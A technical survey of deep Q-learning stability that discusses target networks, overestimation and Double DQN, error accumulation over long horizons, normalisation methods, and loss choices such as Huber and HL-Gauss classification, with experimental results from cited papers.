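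Without LayerNorm, most of the recovery came from the copied layer itself, since the loss was already down to 18% with K = 1. With LayerNorm, learning more steps in parallel steadily closed the gap up to K = 9, but K = 49 did slightly worse, perhaps because the shared features could not support so many heads. The 6% gain means that an agent can match DQN's learning speed with about half the parameters, although training takes just as long. It does not show that copying one layer is better than copying them all, because the full target network in this comparison learned only one Bellman step at a time.

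Vincent and colleagues found that, with the copied layer, each batch update moved the targets less than it did without a target network. The gradients were also closer to those that a full target network would have produced, especially early in training.

The method also helped in streaming learning. On seven Atari games, adding a frozen copy of the last layer with K = 1 made little difference to Stream-Q, which has no target network, but with K = 3 it learned more than 10% faster by the same measure. The benefit here therefore seems to come from learning several steps at once.

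### Functional regularisation and Mellowmax

Another approach computes the target from the current weights and uses the old copy only to restrain the estimates. Piché and colleagues call this functional regularisation, because it penalises changes in the network's outputs rather than in its weights:

loss = ½ [ r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′; θ) − Q(s, a; θ) ]² + (κ/2) [ Q(s, a; θ) − Q(s, a; θ⁻) ]²

The target is again treated as a constant, and κ sets the strength of the restraint. This loss comes from separating the usual update with a target network into an ordinary TD update and a correction. The correction depends on how much the value of the next state has changed since the last copy, but the update applies it to the current state. If the values of the two states tend to move in opposite directions, the correction pushes the weights further from the old copy, as in the example with −2w. Functional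 regularisation compares old and new values of the same state, so it always pulls them together. Its strength also does not depend on γ.

In the four-room maze, functional regularisation helped most when the data were far off-policy. With 95% random actions, no update period gave good results with a target network, whereas results with functional regularisation improved as the period increased up to 500. On six Atari games with ten seeds each, functional regularisation raised DQN's score on every game, from 7,321 to 10,118 on Q*bert, for example. It improved Double DQN, which also uses the old copy to reduce overestimation, on four of the six. The gains for Rainbow were smaller, and its score on Breakout fell. Piché and colleagues tuned κ but kept the standard update period for both methods, which gives functional regularisation some advantage.

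The method does not remove the deadly triad. In the original two-state example, with both states updated equally, γ = 0.99 and κ = 1, w still grows by a factor of 1.23 each completed period, slightly more than with a target network. The method also needs the old copy, so it saves no memory.

Mellowmax replaces the maximum in the target with a smoother function. For m actions it is

mm_ω(s) = (1/ω) log[ (1/m) Σ_a exp(ωQ(s, a)) ]

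The mellowmax of a set of action values lies between their mean and their maximum, and approaches the maximum as the parameter ω grows. For two actions worth 1 and 0.9, it is 0.979 at ω = 30 and 0.999 at ω = 1,000. Several actions influence the target, so it changes more gradually when two of them swap rank. In 2019, Kim and colleagues used mellowmax to train agents on some Atari games without a target network.

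The right ω ranges from 30 for Seaquest to 1,000 for Breakout in their experiments, so Mellowmax replaces the update period with another setting to tune. It also didn't make the target network redundant. Vincent and colleagues point to a 2021 follow-up by Gan and colleagues in which restoring the target network improved results. In Vincent and colleagues' own runs on these two games, Mellowmax also did better with a target network, and copying just the last layer gave much of the same improvement. Bhatt and colleagues used batch normalisation to design an agent that worked without a target network, but it also improved when later researchers put one back.

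## Overestimation and the build-up of error over long horizons

A target network makes the targets change more slowly but does not make them more accurate. Q-learning's targets tend to be too high, because each one uses the maximum of several uncertain estimates. Bootstrapping then passes the error back to earlier states, where it adds to the errors already there.

### Why the maximum is too high

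Suppose two actions both have a true value of 0, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. Each estimate is right on average. But the larger of the two is −1 only when both are too low, and 1 in the other three cases, so it averages 0.5. With independent, normally distributed errors with a variance of 1, the expected maximum is 0.56 for two actions, 0.85 for three and 1.82 for 18, the most actions any Atari game offers.

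The errors need not be independent, or even random. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* gives a proof for a state in which all m actions have the same true value V. If the errors of the estimates add up to zero and their mean square is C, then

max_a Q(s, a) ≥ V + √(C/(m − 1))

For three actions and C = 1, the maximum is at least 0.71 too high. Under these conditions, the bias disappears only if every estimate is exact.

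Tables have this problem too, because random rewards make the entries noisy, and the maximum of noisy entries is too high on average. More visits average the noise away. If each entry is the mean of n samples with unit variance, the bias for three actions is 0.85/√n, which is 0.085 after 100 samples.

A network also makes errors that averaging doesn't remove. The same paper shows this with a noiseless example in which ten actions have identical true values. Each action's estimate is a polynomial fitted to the exact values at a few states, with different states left out for each action. The maximum of the ten curves is above the true value almost everywhere. More flexible polynomials pass through every sample but are further off between them, so the overestimation gets worse.

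Bootstrapping compounds the overestimation. Suppose every state in a long task has three equally good actions, and the network's estimates keep errors of unit variance around their targets. Taking the maximum over the three estimates adds about 0.85 to the next state's bias, and the sum is discounted by γ. If every state has the same bias b, then b = γ(b + 0.85), so b is about 84 when γ = 0.99.

Even a large bias does no harm if it is equal for all actions, because it doesn't change their ranking. DQN slightly overestimated its values in Pong and still played optimally. Usually, though, the errors differ between states and actions, and the agent favours those it has overestimated most. This can help exploration if it leads the agent to try something unfamiliar, but taking the maximum also inflates values that the agent has already updated many times.

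### Double Q-learning and Double DQN

The maximum both selects an action and supplies its value:

max_a′ Q(s′, a′) = Q(s′, argmax_a′ Q(s′, a′))

Here argmax denotes the action with the highest value. An error that makes an action win the comparison therefore also inflates the target. Double Q-learning, which van Hasselt introduced for tables in 2010, separates the two steps. It keeps two tables and updates one of them, chosen at random, after each step. When it updates Q₁, the target is

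y = r + γ Q₂(s′, argmax_a′ Q₁(s′, a′))

and when it updates Q₂, the tables swap roles. If their errors are independent, Q₂ is as likely to underrate the selected action as to overrate it. In the three-action example, the bias falls from 0.85 to 0. The method converges under the same conditions as ordinary Q-learning.

If the actions differ in value, however, the estimate is too low on average. Suppose one action is worth 1 and another 0, again with errors of unit variance. Q₁ selects the worse action 24% of the time, so the expected estimate is 0.76, compared with 1.20 for the ordinary maximum.

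Double DQN gets part of the benefit without training a second network, by using the target network as the second set of estimates:

DQN: y = r + γ Q(s′, argmax_a′ Q(s′, a′; θ⁻); θ⁻)

Double DQN: y = r + γ Q(s′, argmax_a′ Q(s′, a′; θ); θ⁻)

The two sets of weights produce many of the same errors because one is an older copy of the other. Immediately after each update of the copy, they are identical, so the target is the same as in ordinary Q-learning.

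The Atari results, published in 2016, showed that overestimation was a practical problem. DQN overestimated its values in all 49 games tested. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, its scores fell as its estimates rose sharply, while Double DQN stayed much more stable. Since the two agents differed only in which network selected the action, overestimation explains these collapses better than off-policy learning in general does. Double DQN raised the median score from 93.5% to 114.7% of the human tester's, even though it used settings tuned for DQN. It scored higher than DQN on 30 games and lower on 18, including Centipede, where the score fell from 63% to 21%.

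### When lower estimates stop helping

Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, found that Double DQN still overestimates in 56 of 57 Atari games. They returned to the original Double Q-learning idea and trained two Q-functions, each evaluating the actions the other selects. The versions in the table differ in how much of the network the two functions share. The scores are relative to Double DQN's aggregate score over all 57 games.

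| Shared by the two Q-functions | Value estimates | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden layers | usually too high, but less so than Double DQN's in 42 games | +31% |
| Convolutional layers only | lower, often too low | +32% |
| No layers | lowest, often too low | +23% |

The first version outperformed Double DQN on 47 games. Full separation reduced overestimation the most but gave the smallest gain. When Nagarajan and colleagues also gave each of the two separate networks its own replay memory, the estimates fell further and performance dropped substantially. Each network then learned from only half the data, so the lower estimates may not have caused the drop.

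TD3 and SAC, the relatives of DQN for continuous actions, deliberately lean towards low estimates. A separate policy network picks the next action a′, and the target uses the lower of two networks' values:

y = r + γ min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′))

If two independent, normally distributed estimates of a true value of 0 have unit variance, their expected minimum is −0.56. This downward bias offsets the upward error that arises because the policy learns to pick actions with inflated values. Underestimates also spread less easily, since the agent tends to pass over those actions when it computes targets. But if the estimate for a good action is too low, the agent may stop trying it and never collect the data that would correct the mistake.

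### How errors add up along a chain

Overestimation is one source of error in the targets, and an imperfect fit is another. Let ε_k be the error a network makes in fitting the target for a state k steps from the end of a task. Since the target contains the next state's error, the total error is

e_k = ε_k + γe_k−1 = ε_k + γε_k−1 + γ²ε_k−2 + …

The table shows the total when every fit is 0.1 too high.

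| Steps to the end | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 6.3 | 9.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 10.0 | 63 |

A small discount factor limits the build-up, but it also makes distant rewards count for almost nothing. The direction of the errors matters just as much. If each error were 0.1 in size but had a random sign, the errors would mostly cancel, and the typical total after 1,000 steps at γ = 0.999 would be about 2 instead of 63. The maximum is especially harmful because it pushes errors in the same direction at every step.

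The TD error does not show any of this, because in the table its size is only 0.1 at every state, however large the total error becomes.

Limited capacity is one cause of error, but errors can also grow with the horizon when the network has enough capacity. The blog post *Notes on Q-Learning Scalability* describes a network with 257 weights that could represent the true values of a 64-state chain almost exactly. Its errors over five seeds still grew as γ approached 1.

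### n-step returns

An n-step return shortens the chain by adding up n observed rewards before it bootstraps:

y = r_t + γr_t+1 + … + γ^(n−1) r_t+n−1 + γⁿ max_a′ Q(s_t+n, a′)

With n-step returns and n = 50, a task of 1,000 steps needs 20 successive bootstraps instead of 1,000. Rewards also spread back 50 steps at a time. In van Hasselt's Atari runs, longer returns made soft divergence much rarer.

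Using n-step returns has two drawbacks. The sum of 50 independent, equally noisy rewards has 50 times the variance of one reward. The return also includes the consequences of the agent's later actions. Suppose the agent makes a good move, then a mistake that leads to a dead end. A one-step target bootstraps from the state after the good move and can still give that move a high value, but a three-step target lowers the move's value because of the later mistake. This is an off-policy bias, and more data from the same behaviour does not remove it. Stream-Q avoids much of this bias by resetting its traces when the agent explores, but each reset gives up the longer return.

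### The combination lock

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) uses a task designed to isolate the build-up of error. The task is a combination lock with H states in a line and two actions. In each state, one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. Every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal, and there is no discounting (γ = 1), so the true value of a correct action is minus the number of steps remaining. The agent sees each state as a binary code, and the codes are assigned in random order, so it must memorise the correct action for each state.

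In this task, a small error in the estimated values can make the wrong action look better. With 4,096 states, the correct first action is worth about −4,095, and the wrong one is worth only 1 less.

Park and colleagues compared one-step DQN with 64-step DQN on locks with H between 256 and 4,096. Both agents used LayerNorm and double Q-learning, and both learned from fixed datasets that covered every state and action evenly, so exploration played no part. As the lock got longer, the one-step agent's success rate fell faster. The two agents had similar TD errors, but the one-step agent's values were much further from the true ones, and the error grew with distance from the goal. A larger network, a lower learning rate or a slower target network helped the one-step agent little or not at all.

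The comparison somewhat favors the 64-step agent, which was trained on runs of 64 correct or 64 incorrect actions. The correct runs avoid the usual off-policy bias because they contain no mistakes. In the incorrect runs, the target for the first action also includes the effects of the 63 wrong actions that follow, which makes right and wrong actions easier to tell apart. These advantages could explain some of the 64-step agent's higher success rate, but not the one-step agent's growing errors.

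### Robot tasks with a billion transitions

In the second part of the study, Park and colleagues tested whether more data and larger models could overcome the problem in simulated robotics. The agents learned offline, meaning from a fixed dataset without acting, and had to reach whatever goal they were given. The four tasks were moving eight cubes, solving two button puzzles with a robot arm, and steering a humanoid through a giant maze. The researchers generated up to a billion transitions per task, 1,000 times the usual amount. They also gave the agents exact states instead of images and removed goals that the data did not prepare them for.

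None of the four standard methods solved all four tasks, and all of them failed completely on the eight-cube task. The table shows success rates for three methods. SAC+BC is SAC with a penalty for straying from the recorded actions, and its n-step version differs only in the target. SHARSA, the paper's own method, also splits the policy into one part that picks a subgoal 25 or 50 steps ahead and another that picks the actions to reach it.

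| Task | Transitions | SAC+BC, one-step | SAC+BC, n-step | SHARSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight cubes | 1 billion | 0% | 0% | 21% |
| Puzzle with 20 buttons | 1 billion | 16% | 71% | 96% |
| Puzzle with 24 buttons | 1 billion | 16% | 36% | 71% |
| Giant maze | 100 million | 36% | 91% | 53% |

Park and colleagues tried nine other remedies on one-step SAC+BC. These included enlarging the network up to 35-fold, to 591 million parameters, using Transformers, using ten value networks instead of two, increasing the batch size and training five times as long. Several of these helped in the maze, but none worked nearly as well as shortening the horizon on all the tasks. Minimising the residual TD error, which removes the semi-gradient, failed altogether. The standard methods did scale well on easier versions of the tasks with two cubes or 16 buttons, so the implementations and the style of data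 were probably sound.

Value errors alone do not explain the results for the eight cubes. Shorter value chains made no difference there, but a two-level policy that only imitated the data, with no value function, succeeded 27% of the time. Park and colleagues attribute this to a second problem with long horizons, which is that the best action depends on a distant goal in a way too complicated for a single policy network to represent well.

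### Does Q-learning scale?

Park argues in the blog post *Q-learning is not yet scalable* that current Q-learning does not readily scale to problems with more than about 100 meaningful decisions. Park accepts that larger models can learn more tasks of similar difficulty, but uses "scaling" to mean solving longer and harder problems with more data and computing power. Park also notes that the best-known successes of reinforcement learning, from Go to reasoning language models, did not rely on one-step TD learning.

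The argument from past successes is weak because those fields can easily generate new experience and have little need to reuse old data. The experiments are better evidence, but they were all offline, so an agent could not try an overrated action and discover its mistake. The failure of nine remedies also doesn't rule out that another would work. Park and colleagues acknowledge that an even larger network with a lower learning rate might do better, but they lacked the resources to train one. They also cite theoretical work suggesting that long horizons need not be a fundamental obstacle. Because n-step DQN is still a form of Q-learning, the case is strongest against one-step targets.

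A result from 2026 supports Park's diagnosis but suggests that a fairly small change to Q-learning can go a long way. Abraham, Shi and Finn (2026), in *Long-Horizon Q-Learning*, keep the one-step target and add two constraints. For a recorded run that collects discounted reward G between steps i and j, the true values satisfy, on average,

Q∗(s_i, a_i) ≥ G + γ^(j−i) max_a Q∗(s_j, a)

max_a Q∗(s_i, a) ≥ G + γ^(j−i) Q∗(s_j, a_j)

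Acting well from the start cannot be worse than following the recorded actions for a while and acting well afterwards. LQL expresses this as inequalities between the network's earlier and later value estimates, and penalises the network only when its estimates violate them. The penalties raise early estimates that are too low and lower later ones that are too high. A blunder in the recording does little harm, because it reduces the value of following the recording first, which makes the inequality easier to satisfy.

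They tested LQL on five tasks in the same giant maze, training first on recorded data and then by acting.

| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
| One-step TD | 0% |
| n-step TD, n = 4 (the best n) | 38.4% |
| n-step TD, n = 64 | 6.1% |
| LQL, runs of 64 steps | 75.7% |

Every reward in this maze is −1 or 0, so no true value can be above 0. Yet in 14 of 15 one-step runs, the average estimate rose above 0 and kept growing, to more than 900. LQL's estimates stayed in the valid range. Across the main experiments, LQL added only about 5% to the time per update. But when outcomes depend on chance, a lucky run can violate the first inequality even when the estimates are correct, and LQL's penalty then pushes them too high. Abraham and colleagues found that LQL still matched or beat one-step TD when they added random noise to the actions.

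Long returns failed in this test, although 50-step returns had reached a 91% success rate in the same maze in Park's experiments. The amount of data may explain the difference, since Park's 50-step agent succeeded 1% of the time with a million transitions and 82% with 10 million. The two studies also trained their agents differently, so this explanation is not certain. Either way, a value of n that works well in one setting can fail in another.

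Even a well-chosen n only divides the length of the chain by a constant. Park, Oberai and colleagues (2025), in *Transitive RL*, looked for a larger reduction in tasks where the agent must reach a goal g as quickly as possible. If nothing is random and the shortest route takes d steps, the value is γ^d. For any intermediate state w,

V∗(s, g) ≥ V∗(s, w) V∗(w, g)

with equality when w lies on a shortest route. The value of a long route can therefore come from two routes half as long. A route of 1,024 steps needs only 10 rounds of doubling, where one-step TD needs about 1,024 backups. On very long robot tasks, the method outperformed earlier offline methods for reaching goals.

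Overestimation returns because choosing the best w again takes a maximum over uncertain estimates. Transitive RL limits this by considering only states from the same recorded run and replacing the maximum with a softer version. Even with fewer rounds, the total error can still grow in proportion to the route's length. If every fit makes a route look one step too short, for example, that error adds to the errors from both halves. The method therefore gives short routes more weight in training, which keeps errors small in the estimates that longer routes are built from.

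Two papers from September 2026 develop the idea further. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* repeatedly splits each recorded run at its midpoint and trains on the short pieces before the long ones. *GTRL* combines the doubling with ordinary TD learning, and still describes TD's dependence on the horizon as a bottleneck for long offline tasks. All three methods rely on the structure of goal-reaching problems, so they can't directly replace Q-learning in a game where rewards arrive throughout play.

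## Normalisation and changes to the loss

Stability also depends on the network's design and its loss function. In the two-state example, the estimates diverge because the feature for s2 is twice as large as the one for s1, so each update of s1 raises the target more than the estimate. This could not happen if both features were the same size.

### What LayerNorm does

Layer normalisation, or LayerNorm, rescales a layer's activations separately for each input. If the layer's k units have activations f₁ to f_k, with mean μ and variance σ², the output of unit i is

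LN_i(f) = (1/√k) (f_i − μ) / √(σ² + c)

The tiny constant c prevents division by zero. The factor 1/√k makes the effect easier to see, but standard implementations omit it and often let the network learn a further scale and shift for each unit. Activations of 1, 2, 3 and 6 become −0.53, −0.27, 0 and 0.80, and so do activations 100 times as large. The squares of the outputs add up to σ²/(σ² + c), so the length of the output vector is never more than 1 and is normally very close to 1.

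Suppose the last layer computes the value of a state-action pair x as w · φ(x), where φ(x) is the previous layer's output, normalised to unit length. No value can then exceed the length of w. An update with TD error δ adds αδφ(x) to w, which raises the value of x by about αδ and the value of any other pair by at most αδ. The target therefore rises by at most γαδ, and the gap between estimate and target shrinks. The update also changes the earlier layers, but this matters less in wider networks.

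Giving all features the same length does not guarantee stability, because several updates together can raise another state's estimate by more than they raise the estimates of the updated states. In Baird's counterexample, all seven feature vectors have length √5. Updating one of the first six states raises the seventh state's estimate by only 2/5 as much as the updated state's estimate. But when all six have the same TD error and are updated together, the seventh estimate rises by 12 units for every 10 that each of the others rises.

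### A criterion for stability

*Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) gives a further condition for guaranteeing convergence. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the average update with respect to the weights. The condition is that vᵀJv is negative for every direction v in the space of weights, whatever the current weights. The average update then always points towards the solution, where the average update is zero, and the weights converge to it if the learning rates are small enough.

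The quantity vᵀJv is the sum of two parts:

off-policy part = γ E[ (v·∇Q(x′)) (v·∇Q(x)) ] − E[ (v·∇Q(x))² ]

nonlinear part = E[ δ vᵀ∇²Q(x)v ]

Here x is the pair that training updates, x′ is the pair in its target, and ∇²Q is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the value curves as the weights change.

When training updates only s1 in the two-state example, the gradients are 1 and 2, so the off-policy part is 2γ − 1, the same factor that made w grow. With on-policy data this part is always negative, by the same argument as for linear approximators. The nonlinear part is zero for a linear approximator. It must cause the divergence in the spiral example, where the data comes from the policy itself.

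A wide layer keeps the nonlinear part small, because the value computed by a wide network is almost a linear function of its weights, even with LayerNorm. For a layer of k units, the nonlinear part is at most proportional to 1/√k, so quadrupling the width halves the bound.

Width also removes the earlier layers' contribution to the off-policy part, which leaves the last layer. There the gradient is the normalised feature vector itself. Take a direction v of length 1 and let a be the size of v·∇Q(x). Because of LayerNorm, the same quantity for x′ is at most 1, so the off-policy part is at most

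γa − a² ≤ γ²/4

The maximum occurs at a = γ/2, and at γ = 0.99 it is 0.245. An activation function after the normalisation multiplies this maximum by the square of the function's steepest slope. This upper bound holds whichever policy produced the data, whereas there is no upper bound without normalisation. But 0.245 is above zero, so the criterion can still fail.

A little weight decay makes the total negative in a wide enough network, if it subtracts slightly more than 0.245w from the last layer's update and a very small multiple of the other weights from theirs. Gallici and colleagues proved that some finite width is enough, but not how large it must be. Yue and colleagues had argued in 2023, from an analysis of infinitely wide networks, that LayerNorm alone can stabilise TD learning. Gallici's group disagrees because of the leftover 0.245. Since weight decay also pulls the values towards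 0, they recommend it only where LayerNorm is not enough, and at first only on the last layer.

The proof assumes that states, rewards and weights are bounded, that the learning rates meet the same conditions as for a table, and that the data come from a distribution that does not change as the agent learns. It also assumes smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU. Agents used in practice break several of these assumptions, since their data change with their policy and they often use ReLU units and a constant learning rate. Even where the theorem applies, the solution can be far from Q∗ and give a poor policy.

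Gallici's group tested the theory on Baird's counterexample, using a network with one hidden layer of 16 units. LayerNorm with a small amount of weight decay made the estimates converge. Most of the improvement came from LayerNorm, and weight decay alone made little difference.

### Q-learning in many environments at once

The same paper introduces PQN, short for parallelised Q-network, which uses neither a target network nor a large replay memory. On Atari it works in rounds:

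1. The agent plays 128 copies of the game for 32 steps each, using ε-greedy exploration. This produces 4,096 transitions.
2. It computes a λ-return for every transition, working backwards from the last step: R_t = r_t + γ[λR_t+1 + (1 − λ) max_a′ Q(s_t+1, a′)], with λ = 0.65.
3. It shuffles the transitions into 32 batches and trains on each batch twice, which makes 64 updates.
4. It discards the data and starts the next round.

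The parallel copies of the environment replace the replay memory as a source of varied data, and all of that data comes from a recent policy. PQN is still off-policy because it explores with random actions while its targets use the highest-valued action. Its targets stay fixed during the 64 updates of a round, which has a little of the effect of a target network.

Gallici and colleagues ran three seeds per game on Atari. Scores in the table are percentages of human performance, and the ten-game score is an estimate of the median over all 57 games.

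| Agent | Frames | Hours per game | Updates | Ten-game score | Median, 57 games | Games at human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 200 million | 2.5 | 780,000 | 165 | not reported | not reported |
| PQN | 200 million | 1 | 780,000 | 191 | not reported | not reported |
| PQN | 400 million | 2 | 1.4 million | 243 | 245 | 40 |
| Rainbow | 200 million | 100 | 12.5 million | 239 | 230 | 43 |

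PQN matched Rainbow in a fiftieth of the time, but it needed twice as many frames. Much of the speed comes from running the games in parallel, which requires a fast simulator, and from making about a ninth as many updates. PQN did worst on games that are hard to explore, scoring 0 on Montezuma's Revenge and 100 on Private Eye, where Rainbow scored 384 and 4,234. Gallici's group suspects that ε-greedy exploration is too simple for these games.

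The comparison also depends on the rules of the test. In a stricter version of the benchmark, the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the chosen one, and losing a life does not end the episode. PQN still overtook Rainbow in this version, but needed 800 million frames and almost five hours to do so.

Further experiments changed one component at a time. On the ten games, removing LayerNorm reduced the scores significantly. One-step targets (λ = 0) did much worse than λ = 0.65, so PQN's success depends on longer returns as well as normalisation. Adding a replay memory of a million transitions did not change final performance but made training about six times slower. More parallel copies helped, though PQN could learn with few.

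No outside experiment has confirmed that the stability proof explains these results. However, LayerNorm mattered without a target network in both Vincent's tests on DQN and the Stream-Q experiments.

### Batch normalisation with continuous actions

LayerNorm rescales the activations of a layer's units separately for each input. Batch normalisation rescales each unit's activations across a batch of inputs, so the value estimated for a state depends on the other states in the batch. Batch normalisation is standard in image recognition, but for years it had a poor reputation in reinforcement learning.

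*CrossNorm* (Bhatt, Argus and colleagues, 2019) tested both kinds of normalisation in DDPG, the predecessor of TD3, on four simulated robots. Neither kind helped consistently when DDPG had a target network. Without one, plain DDPG learned none of the tasks, while DDPG with LayerNorm trained stably but scored lower on average than standard DDPG with a target network.

"CrossNorm: Normalization for Off-Policy TD Reinforcement Learning" (2019) traces the trouble with batch normalisation to the actions, which are an input to the network in methods such as DDPG. The estimate uses an old action from the replay memory, but the target uses an action from the current policy. If the network processes the two batches separately, it subtracts different averages when computing the estimate and the target. The paper's solution is to process both batches together so that they share the same averages. With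 this change, DDPG learned faster than the standard version, even without a target network.

Subtracting the average seems to be the important part. In Baird's counterexample, subtracting the average feature vector made the estimates converge as long as the average included the features of the next states. Averaging only the current states' features left the method close to divergence.

*CrossQ* (Bhatt, Palenicek and colleagues, 2024) applied the joint batch to SAC, removed its target network and widened its layers. On six simulated robot tasks with ten seeds each, CrossQ made one update per step and matched or beat REDQ and DroQ, which make 20, although REDQ learned faster at first on one task. Training on a humanoid robot took 35 minutes with CrossQ and about 138 with each of the others. Bhatt and colleagues also found that networks with ordinary ReLU units diverged without a target network,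 and that normalisation or bounded activation functions prevented this.

CrossQ was less reliable on harder tasks. Palenicek, Vogt and Peters (2025), in *Scaling Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Batch and Weight Normalization*, found that it learned some tasks slowly or not at all, and that making five updates per step instead of one often made it unstable. Its weights also grew throughout training, and faster with more updates per step.

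Large weights are a particular problem in a normalised network. Multiplying all the weights before a normalisation layer by 3 leaves the output unchanged but divides the gradient by 3. Because the weights are also three times as large, a plain gradient step with the same learning rate produces only a ninth of the relative change. As the weights grow, the network therefore learns more and more slowly, even at a constant learning rate.

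Palenicek's group responded by rescaling the weights of the first two layers to a fixed length after every update, which they call weight normalisation. The output layer has no normalisation after it, so they used weight decay there. Across 25 control tasks with ten seeds each, this version worked well with five updates per step. It performed about as well as BRO, a method that makes ten updates per step, has roughly eight times as many weights and periodically resets its networks.

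Removing weight normalisation hurt performance most. Removing the target network, which Palenicek and colleagues had put back, made no significant difference on one group of tasks but hurt performance almost as much on the other.

### Batch normalisation in games

The mismatch between old and new actions can't occur in DQN or PQN, because their networks take only the state as input and return a value for every action. Yet Gallici and colleagues found that using batch normalisation throughout the network could make PQN worse on Atari. Batch normalisation did help in Craftax, a survival game with large and mostly empty observations, where the best version applied it only to the input.

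Palenicek, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *On BatchNorm Forward Modes in Value-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a different cause. A batch-normalised network can use either the current batch's averages or running averages stored from earlier batches. Software usually uses the current batch's averages during training and the stored ones otherwise, which works well when the data stay the same. In Q-learning, both the weights and the data keep changing, so the stored averages may not fit the states the network now receives.

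The first tests of this used C51, a relative of DQN that predicts the whole distribution of possible returns instead of only their average. The table shows performance relative to C51 without normalisation on 26 Atari games, with three seeds and 5 million frames each.

| Averages used to compute the target | Average score during training | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | 48% | 72% |
| Current batch | 154% | 147% |

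The two versions differ only in this setting. Making the stored averages follow the current data more closely improved performance steadily, which supports the explanation.

Batch normalisation also let C51 reuse its data more. With LayerNorm or no normalisation, C51 stopped improving at about two updates per step and got worse with more. With batch normalisation, its average score over training kept rising up to eight updates per step. Adding weight normalisation and a falling learning rate raised that score to 11.5 times that of standard C51, and the score was still as high at twelve updates per step.

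PQN also normalises when it chooses actions. With the original settings and stored averages, it played Pong no better than at random. Normalising with the current batch instead, both to choose actions and to compute targets, fixed this. On the 26 games, with ten seeds and 400 million frames each, this version reached a typical final score of 4.59 times human level, compared with 4.14 for LayerNorm. Over the whole of training, the two were about equal.

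PQN can normalise over the current batch when it acts because it plays 128 games at once, but an agent in a single environment has no such batch. LayerNorm doesn't need one and has a partial stability proof, so it is the simpler choice to start with. Batch normalisation looks most useful where an agent makes many updates on the same data.

### Clipping rewards and errors

Changing the loss can also limit how far a single sample moves the weights. DQN clips every reward to 1, 0 or −1, but this changes the task. An agent that can collect either two rewards of 1 or a single reward of 100 will prefer the two small ones, because after clipping they total 2 and the large one counts as 1. Stream-Q avoids this by dividing the rewards by a running estimate of their scale, but the scale then changes during training.

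The 2015 version of DQN also limits the TD error in each update to between −1 and 1. This amounts to replacing the squared error with the Huber loss:

L(δ) = ½δ² if |δ| ≤ 1, and |δ| − ½ otherwise

Small errors produce the same gradient as before, but the gradient stops growing once the error exceeds 1. In the two-state example with updates of s1 only, 100 updates now raise w from 1 to about 11 instead of 11,500. The estimate still diverges, but it grows by a fixed amount at each update instead of a fixed percentage.

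The Huber loss can also give the wrong average. Suppose an action gives a reward of 100 with a probability of 1% and nothing otherwise, so its true value is 1. Minimising the squared error gives an estimate of 1. With the Huber loss, the rare error of nearly 100 moves the estimate only as much as an error of 1 would, and the estimate settles near 0.01. Clipping the rewards to 1 first avoids this bias, but only because it lowers the true value to 0.01 as well.

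Whether the Huber loss still helps depends on the rest of the agent. In *Stop Regressing*, Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024) used plain squared error as their DQN baseline because Obando-Ceron and Castro (2021) had found that it outperformed other regression losses. They trained with Adam, an optimiser that divides each gradient by an estimate of its recent size, which already limits the effect of large errors to some extent.

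### Learning values by classification

Farebrother and colleagues went further and replaced regression with classification. They divide the range of possible values into m bins with centres z₁ to z_m. For each action, the network outputs a probability p̂_i for every bin, and the Q-value is their average:

Q(s, a) = Σ_i p̂_i(s, a) z_i

Training turns the usual target into probabilities p_i over the same bins and minimises the cross-entropy, −Σ_i p_i log p̂_i. There are several ways to choose these probabilities. For a target of 2.3 and bins one unit wide, the two-hot method gives a probability of 0.7 to the bin at 2 and 0.3 to the bin at 3. HL-Gauss places a bell curve over the target and gives each bin the area above it:

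| Bin centre | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hot | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| HL-Gauss | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

Both distributions have a mean of 2.3. The gradient with respect to each of the network's outputs is p̂_i − p_i, which stays between −1 and 1 however far the target is from the estimate. The Q-value also cannot leave the range of the bins.

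On 60 Atari games, DQN trained with HL-Gauss outperformed both C51 and DQN trained with the squared error, while the two-hot method did worse than the squared error. C51 uses the same kind of loss as HL-Gauss but also learns the distribution of returns, so its advantage over standard DQN may come mostly from the loss.

The gains were also clear in large networks, which are often hard to train with the squared error. In networks where one part consisted of several parallel copies, known as experts, HL-Gauss scored about 30% higher on 20 Atari games. A single network trained on recorded data from 40 games beat the best previous result by about 45%. In a simulated task where a robot picked up kitchen objects, peak performance was 67% higher.

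Several tests suggest that classification helps mainly with noisy and moving targets. HL-Gauss lost less performance than the squared error when noise was added to the rewards. Its advantage disappeared when the Atari games no longer repeated actions at random. Most of the advantage also disappeared when the agent learned the values of a fixed policy from recorded data, a task in which the target has no maximum over actions. Limiting the range of the values is not enough, since keeping the probabilities but training their average with the squared error brought no benefit.

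It also adds settings to choose, including the range of values, the number of bins and the width of the bell curve. Targets outside the range have to be clipped, so too narrow a range distorts the values.

Palenicek and colleagues later tested HL-Gauss in PQN on the 26 Atari games. It raised the final score from 4.14 to about 4.67 times human level with LayerNorm, but only from 4.59 to about 4.67 with batch normalisation. The benefits of HL-Gauss and batch normalisation evidently overlap, so the gain from a new loss depends on how well the network is already normalised.

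## How a network loses its ability to learn during training

A network can gradually lose plasticity, the ability to fit new targets, even while its values stay finite and plausible. Its scores level off, and new data barely change its predictions. This decline is called plasticity loss.

A table can't lose plasticity, because each update closes the same fraction of the gap between an entry and its target, however often the entry has changed. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) gives evidence that linear approximators and deep networks without nonlinear units also keep their plasticity. In an ordinary network, each update depends on the current weights, so earlier training affects how quickly the network can learn something new.

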